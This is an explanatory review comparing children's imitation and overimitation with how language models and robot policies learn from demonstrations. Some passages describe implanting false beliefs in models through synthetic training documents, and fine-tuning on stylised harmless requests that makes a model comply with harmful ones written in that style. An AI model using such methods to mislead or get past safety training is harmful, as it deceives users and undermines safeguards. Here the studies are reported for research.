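In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) question whether a language model should count as a learner like a child. They compare it to writing, print and libraries, which help people pass on what others have discovered. They call language models "efficient imitation engines" and contrast imitation with innovation, which requires contact with the world. A student may answer an exam question correctly by remembering the lesson or by understanding it well enough to solve a new problem, and an examiner can't tell which from the answer alone.

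Children who are trying to learn a skill tend to copy what the demonstrator meant to do and leave out apparent mistakes and failed attempts. Overimitation, in which children also copy useless steps, complicates this picture. Yiu and colleagues still see human imitation as guided by goals and an understanding of causes from an early age, while they describe a language model's imitation as mapping one pattern to another.

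In the first test, 42 children aged three to seven had to solve problems without the usual tool. For example, to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, a child could choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee, but only the pot would work. Children chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 96%. Language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, were almost as good as people at saying which objects belonged together, but were much more likely than people to choose the lid when they needed the pot.

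In the second test, children experimented with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks made it light up. The researchers described the children's trials to several language models, which struggled to draw the right conclusions.

Both results are out of date. Current models solve far harder problems, including ones whose answers they could not have copied. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't refute the claim that imitation alone falls short of innovation. The term "imitation engine" therefore describes one part of a current model's training better than it describes the finished model.

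### Whom children choose to learn from

If people imitate because they want to, they should be selective about whom they copy. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, a previously accurate speaker and a previously inaccurate one gave children conflicting names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds asked the accurate speaker for information and accepted what she said, but three-year-olds didn't distinguish between the two. Both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing them. The preference extended to nonverbal information.

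In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini and colleagues (2007) made the choice harder by letting both speakers make mistakes. Four-year-olds still trusted whoever had been right more often. Three-year-olds did so only when one speaker had been right every time, which suggests that a single error could lose their trust.

Children can also choose whom to learn from before they know how accurate each speaker has been. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, tested 225 children aged four to eleven with an invented word. One speaker said that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but uninformative. Another said that a dibleur is a bird, which could have been false. Children as young as four preferred to learn from the more informative speaker, but switched when her claims were clearly wrong.

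Children also respond to qualities other than accuracy and knowledge. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* lists studies in which their choices depended on an informant's moral conduct, attractiveness, age or membership of the child's own group. An attractive person isn't more likely to know the name of an object, so the attractiveness findings fit Byrnes's example of the admired skateboarder better than they fit the idea that children calculate who is probably right.

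The closest test of admiration is an experiment on prestige in *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012). Twenty-three children, aged about four on average, watched a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways while two bystanders watched only one of the adults for ten seconds. The children then saw each adult alone, using another toy, choosing a drink or naming an object, and made their own choices. The odds that a child would copy an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.58). This effect appeared for toys and for food and drink, but not for names. In a second study, an adult whom bystanders had watched using objects had more influence on how children used objects, but not on what they wanted to eat. An adult whom bystanders had watched expressing food preferences had more influence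 on what children wanted to eat, but not on how they used objects.

The children in the first study copied the watched adult more, but when the researchers asked whom they would rather play with and who was more popular, they chose her no more often than chance. Byrnes could reply that the motive was unconscious, but the bystanders might also have simply drawn the children's attention to her. Heyes (2017), in *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, argues that research of this kind often doesn't separate what selective copying is good for from the psychological process that produces it. Copying well-regarded people may be a good way to acquire useful skills even if the process behind it is ordinary attention. The studies of children therefore show that human learners are selective, but not that a wish to resemble someone is the cause.

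### Whether models learn more from reliable sources

A learner without wishes could also favor some sources if its training had linked them with useful information. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning a small language model in two rounds.

The first round used made-up aliases for famous people, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training examples defined an alias, and others asked and answered questions about the person behind it. Every definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources. The reliable source's definitions always agreed with the answers, so if it defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". The unreliable source's definitions never agreed with the answers. For example, it might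 define abc as Socrates when the answers about abc described somebody else.

The second round contained only definitions of new aliases. Both sources were now correct, but the round included no questions and answers that could show this. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the previously reliable source. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. The researchers call it implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later examples without being designed to.

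The model learned to predict both sources' definitions equally well, and the difference appeared only when it had to use them. This is a little like the children who had learned the attacker's actions but did not perform them. The model probably didn't recall who had told it something and decide whether to believe it. The researchers looked for a trace of the source in the model's internal activity while it answered, and in the standard version of the experiment they found none. They favour the explanation that, after the first round, learning a definition from the reliable source changed the parameters in a direction that also helped with questions about that alias, more so than learning one from the unreliable source. They don't know why this happened. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead describes the model as inferring the source's reliability as the hypothesis that explains the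 answers.

One result counts against describing this as trust. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions from a new source than on those from the reliable one. They could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two rounds.

With more realistic text, the effect of the source has been hard to find. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their 40,000 documents of false information so that the people and institutions in them were well known, fictional or absent, and the model adopted the false facts just as strongly in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

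The researchers then added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted the false facts, except for egregious ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The documents' content therefore influenced the models more than their source did.

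The two experiments may not conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues set up their training data so that each source's name perfectly predicted whether its definitions were useful. When they weakened that link until the name predicted nothing, the difference between the sources disappeared. Slocum and colleagues gave their models no such training about the institutions in the documents, so any distrust would have had to come from earlier training.

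Models can also use detailed information about sources to learn from text faster. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that putting detailed labels, such as a web address or a fine-grained quality score, in front of pretraining documents let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Coarse labels gave no such speedup. These results do not show that the model believes better sources more.

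Models show the clearest selectivity when they read about a source in their prompt. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models the records of two fictional villagers who forecast a river's level, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six gave a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence, out of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed it. Five extended much of this trust to claims about hidden natural causes, such as what had started a fever, but almost none to claims about spirits. Children in the prestige experiment also limited a demonstrator's influence to certain subjects.

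Not every model responds this way. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the open model Gemma followed wrong answers 1.3% of the time when the prompt described their source as right in 20% of cases, and 58.6% of the time when the figure was 90%. GPT-5.4's responses changed much less. In both studies, the models weighed testimony they could read, and their parameters stayed the same. A model's good judgement about sources in a conversation is therefore poor evidence that it will be equally careful about its training data.

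### What survives if the mechanisms differ

Comparing children with models can be useful even if they learn by different processes, as long as the comparison concerns the information in a demonstration. If a value and a surface feature always appear together, as with the patient who kept choosing family doctors, the demonstrations alone can't show which one matters. This is true whether the learner is a child, a language model or a statistician, so the tests that separate value from manner in models are needed for children too.

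Motives are harder to infer from imitation in a model than in a child. If a child copies a generous adult when they could have copied a selfish one, that choice is some evidence of what they care about. Copying a generous response in SFT doesn't provide this evidence about a model, because training would have pushed it just as hard towards a selfish response. Developers also can't count on the model to discount a careless or cruel demonstrator, so they have to remove bad examples themselves.

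Children and models that behave alike in one experiment may behave differently under other conditions. Preschoolers and the model with two sources both learned more from the source that had been right before. But the model's preference disappeared when the definitions gave the famous name before the alias, and a child's trust in a teacher probably doesn't depend on word order.

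## Why do children copy actions that serve no purpose?

Overimitation, the copying of steps that visibly do nothing, generally becomes more common as children get older. Psychologists disagree about whether children do this because they misunderstand how an object works or because they accept a rule about how to use it. Children learn something like a value only in the second case.

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used a puzzle box that many later researchers adopted. A reward lies at the bottom of a tube behind a small door in the front. The demonstrator first removes a bolt from the top of the box and pokes a stick into the hole underneath, where it hits a barrier. She then opens the front door and pulls out the reward with the stick.

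Suppose a demonstrator pokes a stick into the top hole of a box, then slides open a door to get a reward. A child who goes straight to the door and gets the reward in their own way is emulating. A child who slides the door because the demonstrator did, when lifting it would also have worked, is imitating. A child who pokes the stick into the top hole even though the box is transparent, with a visible barrier between the hole and the reward, is overimitating. In *Over-imitation*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) use the term only for copying steps that learners can see are unnecessary. If the box is opaque, a child could reasonably guess that poking the top hole helps to release the reward.

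### Chimpanzees and children with the same box

Horner and Whiten tested 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. Half of each group started with an opaque box and then used a transparent one, and the other half did the reverse. The table gives the median share of pokes that went into the useless top hole.

| | Opaque box | Transparent box |
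|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step, then mostly dropped it once they could see the barrier. Those that started with the transparent box kept ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque, as if they had already learned that it led nowhere. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, and avoided food behind a transparent screen. Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so with the opaque box they may have learned only where to poke.

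The children copied the useless step whether or not they could see the barrier. They did so even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and had left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. She took these precautions because children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying her.

### Training children to spot unnecessary steps

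In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to teach children not to copy useless actions. They first trained 63 children aged three to five on eight everyday containers. For example, the experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur, then asked whether he had needed the feather. He praised children who called the tapping silly and corrected those who didn't. Next, he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again including a useless step. He then told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room.

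The researchers used three such objects. For children who had watched him open the object, the odds of performing the useless step were 147, 22 and 5 times as high as for children who had received the training but had not watched. Children who had done best in the training copied just as much as the rest.

The experimenter then told each child that the study was over. A moment later he pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready for the next participant. Copying did not fall significantly on two of the objects. It fell on the third, but children still performed the useless step four times as often as children who had never seen it.

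The researchers warned another 29 children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra" and told them directly not to copy it. These children copied about as much as the first group. The researchers split them between two objects, so a moderate drop in copying could have been missed, but the warning clearly didn't stop it.

However, the children did not always copy how the experimenter performed a step. Some saw the experimenter rotate a metal basket, a useless step, by an awkward handle near the centre. Of those who copied the rotation, 78% used an easier grip. Lyons and colleagues take this as a sign that the children were trying to be efficient and therefore believed that the rotation did something. But children who thought a rule required the rotation could also have chosen an easier grip, because a rule can require a step without specifying how to do it. For example, a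 rule that visitors must knock before entering need not specify which hand to use.

### Four explanations

Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as causally necessary. This usually serves children well, because they are surrounded by devices whose workings they can't see. On this account, when an adult deliberately adds a useless step, such as tapping a box before opening it, children copy the step because they wrongly believe the box won't open without it.

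On the norm account, the child may know that the tapping does nothing but thinks it is part of how the activity should be done. *Why do children overimitate?* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2013) compares this to football, where picking up the ball and carrying it over the goal line would be more efficient but would no longer be football.

A child may also copy to get on with the demonstrator or be like them. This affiliation account is associated with the psychologists Over and Carpenter. According to Hoehl and colleagues, they think that children sometimes approach a task with a social goal and sometimes with the goal of learning how something works.

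Finally, copying everything may be sensible when a skill is too hard to work out by reasoning, as in Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting. Suppose that copying an apparently useless step takes two seconds, while leaving out a necessary one wastes an hour. The learner does better to copy the step if there is more than a 1-in-1,800 chance that it matters. A novice can seldom be that sure a step is useless. This explains why a tendency to copy would be useful, but not what makes a child copy, which could be a false belief, a sense of what is proper or a wish to fit in. It also suggests that learners will drop useless steps as they gain experience.

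| Why the child copies | After seeing someone succeed without the step | When someone else leaves the step out |
|---|---|---|
| The step seems causally necessary | Should stop copying | Has no reason to object once it has worked |
| The step is how one ought to do it | Should go on copying | Should object, even after it has worked |
| Copying helps the child affiliate | Should go on if it still pleases the demonstrator | Has no obvious reason to object |
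| Copying is a good policy under uncertainty | Should gradually drop the step | No clear prediction |

### Do children believe that the useless step works?

Lyons and colleagues' best evidence came from an object made of two halves, with the useless step on one half and the toy turtle children were trying to retrieve in the other. Children often copied the step when a connector joined the halves, but when the experimenters removed the connector, they performed it no more than children who had not watched a demonstration. If they had only wanted to please the adult or join in a game, removing the connector should not have mattered.

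Other findings also suggest that children's beliefs about causes affect what they copy. According to *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, children copy more after earlier failure and when a tool's usefulness in one step seems to carry over to another. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Schleihauf and others in which five-year-olds first saw an adult get a reward with only the necessary action. The children then left out the useless steps completely. Even after a second adult demonstrated those steps, the children performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

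A false belief of this kind could come from sound reasoning. Suppose a child gives a 20% chance that tapping a box is necessary, and thinks that a knowledgeable teacher would always include a necessary step but would include an unnecessary one only 10% of the time. After the teacher taps the box, Bayes' rule gives

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

so the child should now think that the tap probably matters. If the adult seems to be fiddling with the box and would include an unnecessary step half the time, the answer is only 0.33. And if the tap is on a separate object, so that the child starts with a probability of 0.1%, even the teacher's demonstration raises it only to about 1%.

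*Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information* (Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, 2025) compared models of this type with the behaviour of 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys. Each saw two actions followed by a reward. The researchers varied how plausible it was that the actions caused the reward, and how deliberate and communicative the demonstrator seemed. Both factors affected what both species copied, but the results suggest that only the children took the communicative cues to mean that the demonstrator was teaching them. If so, children's greater copying could come partly from a better understanding of teachers.

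The causal account explains less well why children copy a step after seeing that it isn't needed. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which five-year-olds learned a sequence with useless steps from a friendly adult. The children then watched a second adult, who ignored the children, get the same reward without those steps. They kept performing the useless steps even though they were alone at the box and free to use any method. They switched to the efficient method if the second adult had spoken to them and made eye contact.

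Children's own explanations are also evidence against the idea that they copy useless actions simply because they think those actions are necessary. In 2011, Kenward and two colleagues asked five-year-olds why they were going to perform a useless step. Many said they didn't know, although they could explain the necessary one. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) reports that only 10% gave a causal reason. Children may hold causal beliefs that they can't put into words, but Marsh and colleagues made that less likely in their own study by using very simple objects. In one task, a demonstrator unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice with a finger, then opened it and took out a toy duck. The experimenter told the children, aged five to eight, to get the duck out as quickly as they could. Many still tapped the lid, and children who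 copied such actions were more likely to rate them as silly afterwards.

### Objecting when someone else leaves it out

Keupp and colleagues studied what children do when another player skips the useless step. They showed three games to 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. In one game, the experimenter turned a clock hand on a separate box, which was the useless step, then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. She described this to half of the children as ringing the bell. For the others, she first showed that the bell could ring, then said she would do something else, called "daxing", and performed the whole sequence.

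On their own turn, every child copied the useless step in at least one game. A puppet then played each game twice, once with the step and once without, and got the same result both times. Children protested in 29% of the trials in which the puppet left the step out, and hardly ever when the puppet included it. About half of the children protested at least once, and most of the clear protests were worded as rules, such as "No, you must do it like this". Children protested more if the experimenter had called the game "daxing".

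Some of these protests came after the puppet had rung the bell. A child who had thought the clock hand was necessary now had evidence that it wasn't, and so had no causal reason to complain. Affiliation doesn't explain the complaints either, unless the child also believes that everyone ought to copy the adult, which is itself a belief about a norm. Kenward (2012) had reported similar protests a year earlier in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative and enforce their performance*.

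The evidence that children copy useless steps because they see them as norms has limits. The five-year-olds told the experimenter that leaving out the step was wrong and including it was right, but the three-year-olds' answers were no different from guessing. Half of the children never protested, and they may have copied for another reason. In *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025), the researchers expected 101 children aged three to six to copy a useless step more if two people had performed it in coordination, because that should make it look more like a convention. The children copied it about as much as when one person had performed it alone.

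In the daxing study by Keupp and colleagues, nearly all the children copied an unnecessary action on a separate object, whereas the children tested by Lyons and colleagues copied the unnecessary action only when a connector joined the two parts. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that social pressure explains such differences. Lyons and colleagues left each child alone, while Keupp and colleagues had an adult stay in the room, facing away. Causal beliefs may therefore matter most when nobody is pressuring the child.

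### The demonstrator and the audience

In a 2011 experiment that Hoehl and colleagues describe, Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank had two adults open a box in front of a child, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other gave the child the box. The children tended to copy the adult who had stayed. They had seen both methods work, so their choice depended more on which adult was present than on how the box opened.

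Marsh and colleagues expected children to copy a live demonstrator more than one on video, since a child can have a social relationship only with someone who is there. They found this among the older of the 94 children they tested. They also expected eye contact to increase copying, but the older children copied more without it. This result is hard to reconcile with the affiliation account, unless children read eye contact as something other than friendliness.

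In *Children over-imitate adults and peers more than puppets*, Stengelin, Ball and colleagues (2023) tested 72 German children aged four to six. The children copied adults and other children more than they copied puppets. This fits both the affiliation account and the norm account, because children have less reason to seek a puppet's friendship or to treat it as a guide to how people do things. The children also copied steps that touched the reward container more than steps that didn't, whoever the demonstrator was, which suggests they were considering causes as well.

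Infants seem to be more selective than older children. In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp with her head. According to Hoehl and colleagues, infants tended not to copy this if her hands had been occupied, which gave her a reason to use her head. They were more likely to use their own heads if her hands had been free. Hoehl and colleagues don't count this as overimitation, because using the head does switch on the lamp. But in later work with children aged 14 to 36 months, the selectivity disappeared during the second year. The older children copied the adult whether or not she had been free to act otherwise, and looked at her as they did so, perhaps to check that she was watching.

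People also copy useless steps when nobody seems to be testing them. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it with several useless steps as someone approached. Most of the children and adults who then tried the box copied every useless step, although they didn't know they were in an experiment and the stranger had not tried to teach them. This makes it hard to explain overimitation as a wish to please experimenters, which is also a suspected influence in the Bobo doll studies. Overimitation may still be more common in laboratory experiments. Hoehl and colleagues mention a 2015 study in which most preschoolers copied the useless steps during the experiment but switched to the efficient method once they heard it was over, unlike the children tested by Lyons and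 colleagues.

The zoo result fits a policy of copying first and refining later, but evidence of the refining is harder to find. On the transparent version of the puzzle box, children just under two copy almost none of the useless steps, while adults copy nearly all of them, even though adults have far more experience of which parts of a simple device matter. Hoehl and colleagues note that few researchers have given people enough attempts to see whether they eventually drop the extra steps.

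### Other species and other societies

Zanna Clay and Claudio Tennie tested whether children and bonobos would copy gestures that had no plausible role in opening a box. As Science News reported in *When kids imitate others, they're just being human*, they showed 77 children aged three to five and 46 bonobos a small box with a treat inside. Before opening it, the experimenter made odd gestures, such as rubbing the box with the back of a hand and twisting a wrist in the air. The vast majority of the children copied the gestures, but none of the bonobos did. Some of the difference could be because only the children were watching a member of their own species. Even so, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that disputes other claims about what sets humans apart, accepts that there is no evidence of overimitation in apes.

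Humans may not be the only animals that overimitate. *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver* describes earlier tests in which dogs were still touching irrelevant dots, set well apart from the food, on their fourth attempt. The dogs may have thought that the dots produced food, or they may have had a social reason for touching them. The same question arises for children, but children can give spoken evidence of their reasons, such as telling a puppet that it is doing the task wrong.

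The tendency to copy useless steps also varies between human societies. Earlier researchers had found that San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia copied such steps about as much as children in Brisbane. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, argued that these groups had long been in close contact with Western societies. They used a transparent puzzle box to test two neighbouring peoples in the Congo Basin, the Aka, who hunt and gather, and the Ngandu, who farm. Among children aged four to seven who got the reward, 60% of the Aka emulated, meaning they reached the goal without copying the useless steps, compared with 15% of the Ngandu and none of the Western children in comparable studies. Among Aka adults who got the reward, only 11% emulated.

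Only about 19 children from each group saw a demonstration, and not all of them got the reward. But the difference between Aka children and adults suggests that overimitation can develop later than in Scotland or Connecticut. Berl and Hewlett point out that the Ngandu go to school and emphasise respect for elders. Hoehl and colleagues report a related pattern in Vanuatu, where parents are more likely than American parents to regard conformity as intelligent and good behaviour. Children in both countries copied a great deal when the experimenter presented an action as a convention. When she presented it as a way of getting something done, the children in Vanuatu copied more than the American children. Children may therefore have to learn which activities call for exact copying.

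### What overimitation implies for values

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the experiments, so a child who copies an adult's unnecessary tap on a box could have learned any of several things. If the causal account is right, the child mistakenly believes the tap helps open the box. Showing them that the box opens without it should end the copying, even if what they care about stays the same. A child who copies to affiliate wanted the adult's company or approval before the demonstration, and uses the tap only as a way to get it.

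On the norm account, the child learns a standard from the demonstration itself. The protests are the best evidence for this, because the children applied the standard to somebody else and kept to it after seeing that it made no practical difference. Children may even keep to such a standard when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In a 2011 study by Lyons and others, children raced an orangutan puppet to a reward and repeatedly lost because they would not skip the useless steps. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the puppet should perform the steps too, though Lyons and colleagues attributed the copying to a causal mistake.

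In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, children copied a useless step less when it made the experimenter lose a valuable item. They also responded differently to a puppet that performed the step or left it out. This suggests that the children cared more about avoiding harm than about performing the step properly. They may still have had a standard for performing it, just as people who value honesty may still lie to protect someone.

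In the daxing study, each child played on the same apparatus the adult had used, so the results don't show whether a child would expect the same step on a new one. To count as a value rather than a rule for one game, that expectation would have to carry over to unfamiliar situations.

The experimenter had made up daxing for the study and had no reason to believe that anyone ought to turn the clock hand before ringing the bell, so the children didn't get this standard from the demonstrator's own values either. Keupp and colleagues suggest the name "promiscuous normativity" for children's readiness to see norms where there are none. Copying can therefore give a learner a standard that the demonstrator doesn't hold, much as fine-tuning can give a model a preference that its AI demonstrator showed only when instructed to.

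## Do models copy the parts of a demonstration that do no work?

Language models do copy useless parts of demonstrations, and SFT trains them to, because every token of the response counts towards the loss. It is harder to tell which of three kinds of copying has occurred. A model may reproduce a step that achieves nothing, as children do when they overimitate. It may reproduce a layout that seems useless but helps it reach the answer. Or it may act on a cue that merely accompanied the demonstrator's real reason for acting. Robotics researchers were studying misleading cues years before ChatGPT, and a robot's mistakes are easier to see than a language model's.

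### Braking because the brake light is on

In behavioural cloning, the robotics counterpart of SFT, a policy (a program that chooses actions from what it observes) learns to predict what an expert would do. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies that learn from pictures taken inside a car. One sees the whole picture, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

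Training a policy only to predict the driver's actions rewards this mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver stops for five pedestrians, braking for 40 frames each time. The brake light follows the pedal by one frame. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after the stop ends, so it matches the driver on 990 frames. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges 3% of frames matches the driver on only 970. Training therefore favours the policy that relies on the light. But when that policy drives the car, it never brakes, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed.

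*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the error as a gap between two probabilities. In the example, the driver is braking in 195 of the 200 frames in which the light is on, so P(brake | light on) is 0.975. If a mechanic rewired the light to stay on, the driver would brake no more often than before:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake) = 0.2

Here "do" means that someone sets the light instead of observing it. The recording contains only lights that the driver's own braking turned on, so behavioural cloning learns the 0.975.

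Testing the policy on further recordings doesn't expose the problem, because the light comes on with braking in those too. De Haan and colleagues showed this with Atari games by adding a small number to the screen that showed the player's previous action. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the policy without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where a policy given the car's past positions predicted the expert better but averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38 for a policy without that history. Both figures varied widely.

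SFT has the same structure, since the model trains on the demonstrator's text but later has to continue its own text. A low loss on new demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the model responds to the same things as the demonstrator.

### Showing the learner what matters

To fix this, De Haan and colleagues trained one policy that could ignore any combination of its inputs, tried different combinations in the game and worked out which inputs went with high scores. The 30 inputs they used for Pong allow 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, so they estimated each input's contribution instead of testing every combination. The method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. They also tried asking the expert what to do wherever different combinations led to different actions. This helped in two simple control tasks but not in the Atari games.

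*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses what it describes as the most common form of the problem, in which a policy repeats the expert's last action. Its method trains a second network to detect the misleading information inside the policy, and trains the policy to make that detection fail. Learning from people's judgements instead of their actions does not avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study by Tien and others in which models learned to score robot behaviour from preferences between pairs of attempts. The models picked up misleading cues in all three tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. RL using such a score would then reward the wrong behaviour.

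More demonstrations don't help if they all share the same coincidence. Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands 20 cm to the cup's left. If c is the cup's position and b the bowl's, then c = b + 20 throughout, and the rule

target = w·c + (1 − w)(b + 20)

fits perfectly for any value of w. With w = 1 the robot reaches for the cup, and with w = 0 it reaches for a spot beside the bowl. If someone then moves the bowl by 30 cm, the robot misses by 30 cm with w = 0 and by 15 cm with w = 0.5. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give the general version of this argument for linear policies and conclude that the teacher has to supply what the demonstrations can't.

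In this method, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and names relevant things aloud while demonstrating. The robot first trains on images with the rest of the picture blacked out. It then learns to extract the same information from the full picture, so it doesn't need markers or speech when it works alone.

Ten people tried the method by teaching a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they gave about eleven ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. The researchers then trained one policy on 15 ordinary demonstrations and another on 13 marked ones, each set representing seven minutes of teaching. The robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with marked demonstrations and about 40% with ordinary ones. However, the comparison used only nine test layouts and three training runs, and eight of the ten teachers had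 interacted with robots before. In a simulated task, the method also almost always picked up a block from the middle of a table after demonstrations that had shown it only at the sides. In that task, the system also had extra pictures of the block in other positions, which ordinary cloning did not use, so the markers may not explain all of its success.

### Serving the same purpose with a different object

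A robot that had learned the purpose of a demonstration should be able to emulate it, reaching the same result by its own means. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests this at four levels. The robot receives a video of a person doing a task and then has to do the task in its own scene. In one example, the person makes tea with a tea bag. At the first level, the robot has the same objects in the same places and could replay the movement. At the second, the tea bag has moved. At the third, loose leaves replace the tea bag. At the fourth, there is only matcha powder, which the robot has to mix in instead of steeping.

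The researchers pretrained four policies on other tasks, fine-tuned them on ten demonstrations of each new task and ran them on real robots. The table gives the share of attempts that human judges counted as successful.

| Policy | Same scene | Objects moved | Similar object | Object with a different use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
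| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that using an object in a different way is the main barrier to imitating a person's intent. The average success rate does fall at the last level, but XSkill accounts for about two-thirds of that fall, and ACT's rate didn't change. A substitute object may also be harder to handle, which would lower success even for a robot with the right goal. Training also gave every level equal supervision, so a policy might succeed at the last level by copying demonstrations of the substitute action, without inferring any purpose. The evidence is clearer that the policies did poorly on tasks for which they had no robot demonstrations. In simulation, none succeeded in more than 13% of attempts.

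These failures are almost the reverse of overimitation. The children who poked a stick into the useless hole also opened the door and got the sticker. The robots often didn't reach the goal, and the benchmark included no useless step for them to copy.

### The style of a request as a misleading cue

Language models can pick up a misleading cue from harmless data. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 harmless instructions written in a particular style, such as requests for a list or a poem. The model then complied with harmful requests much more often when they were written in that style. Replacing some of the training data with plainly worded instructions reduced the effect.

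This resembles the brake light example. In the training data, requests for a list always came with a harmless subject and a helpful answer, so nothing in the loss distinguished "help because the subject is harmless" from "help because the user wants a list". To break this correlation, Xiao and colleagues added a small number of safety examples in the same style. Across three models, this preserved safety better than five other defences.

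They also compared how 36 existing models responded to harmful requests with and without such phrases, and 32 complied more often when the phrase was present. This is less convincing evidence about style, because removing the phrase can leave a bare topic with no instruction, and a model might respond differently for that reason alone.

### Confidence without knowledge

As OpenAI found with ChatGPT, a model can learn to sound as confident as its demonstrator without learning the facts. Suppose 10,000 demonstrations each state a different fact, and none contains "I think" or "I'm not sure". The training data then contains each fact once and the confident tone 10,000 times, so the model will probably learn the tone well before most of the facts.

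The driving policy could at least have responded to the pedestrian. Here the real cause of the demonstrator's behaviour is what the demonstrator knows, which the prompt doesn't contain. Even a model that used every part of the prompt correctly could not learn from these examples when to sound sure. Developers would have to choose demonstrations based on the facts the model has. For example, they could question the model first, then write "I don't know" as the demonstrated answer wherever it lacks the fact.

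Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when fine-tuning includes facts that are new to a model. They first asked a model factual questions repeatedly to find out which ones it could already answer. Then they fine-tuned it on sets of questions and answers with different proportions of new facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided much of the damage, because by then the model had fitted most of the familiar examples and few of the new ones.

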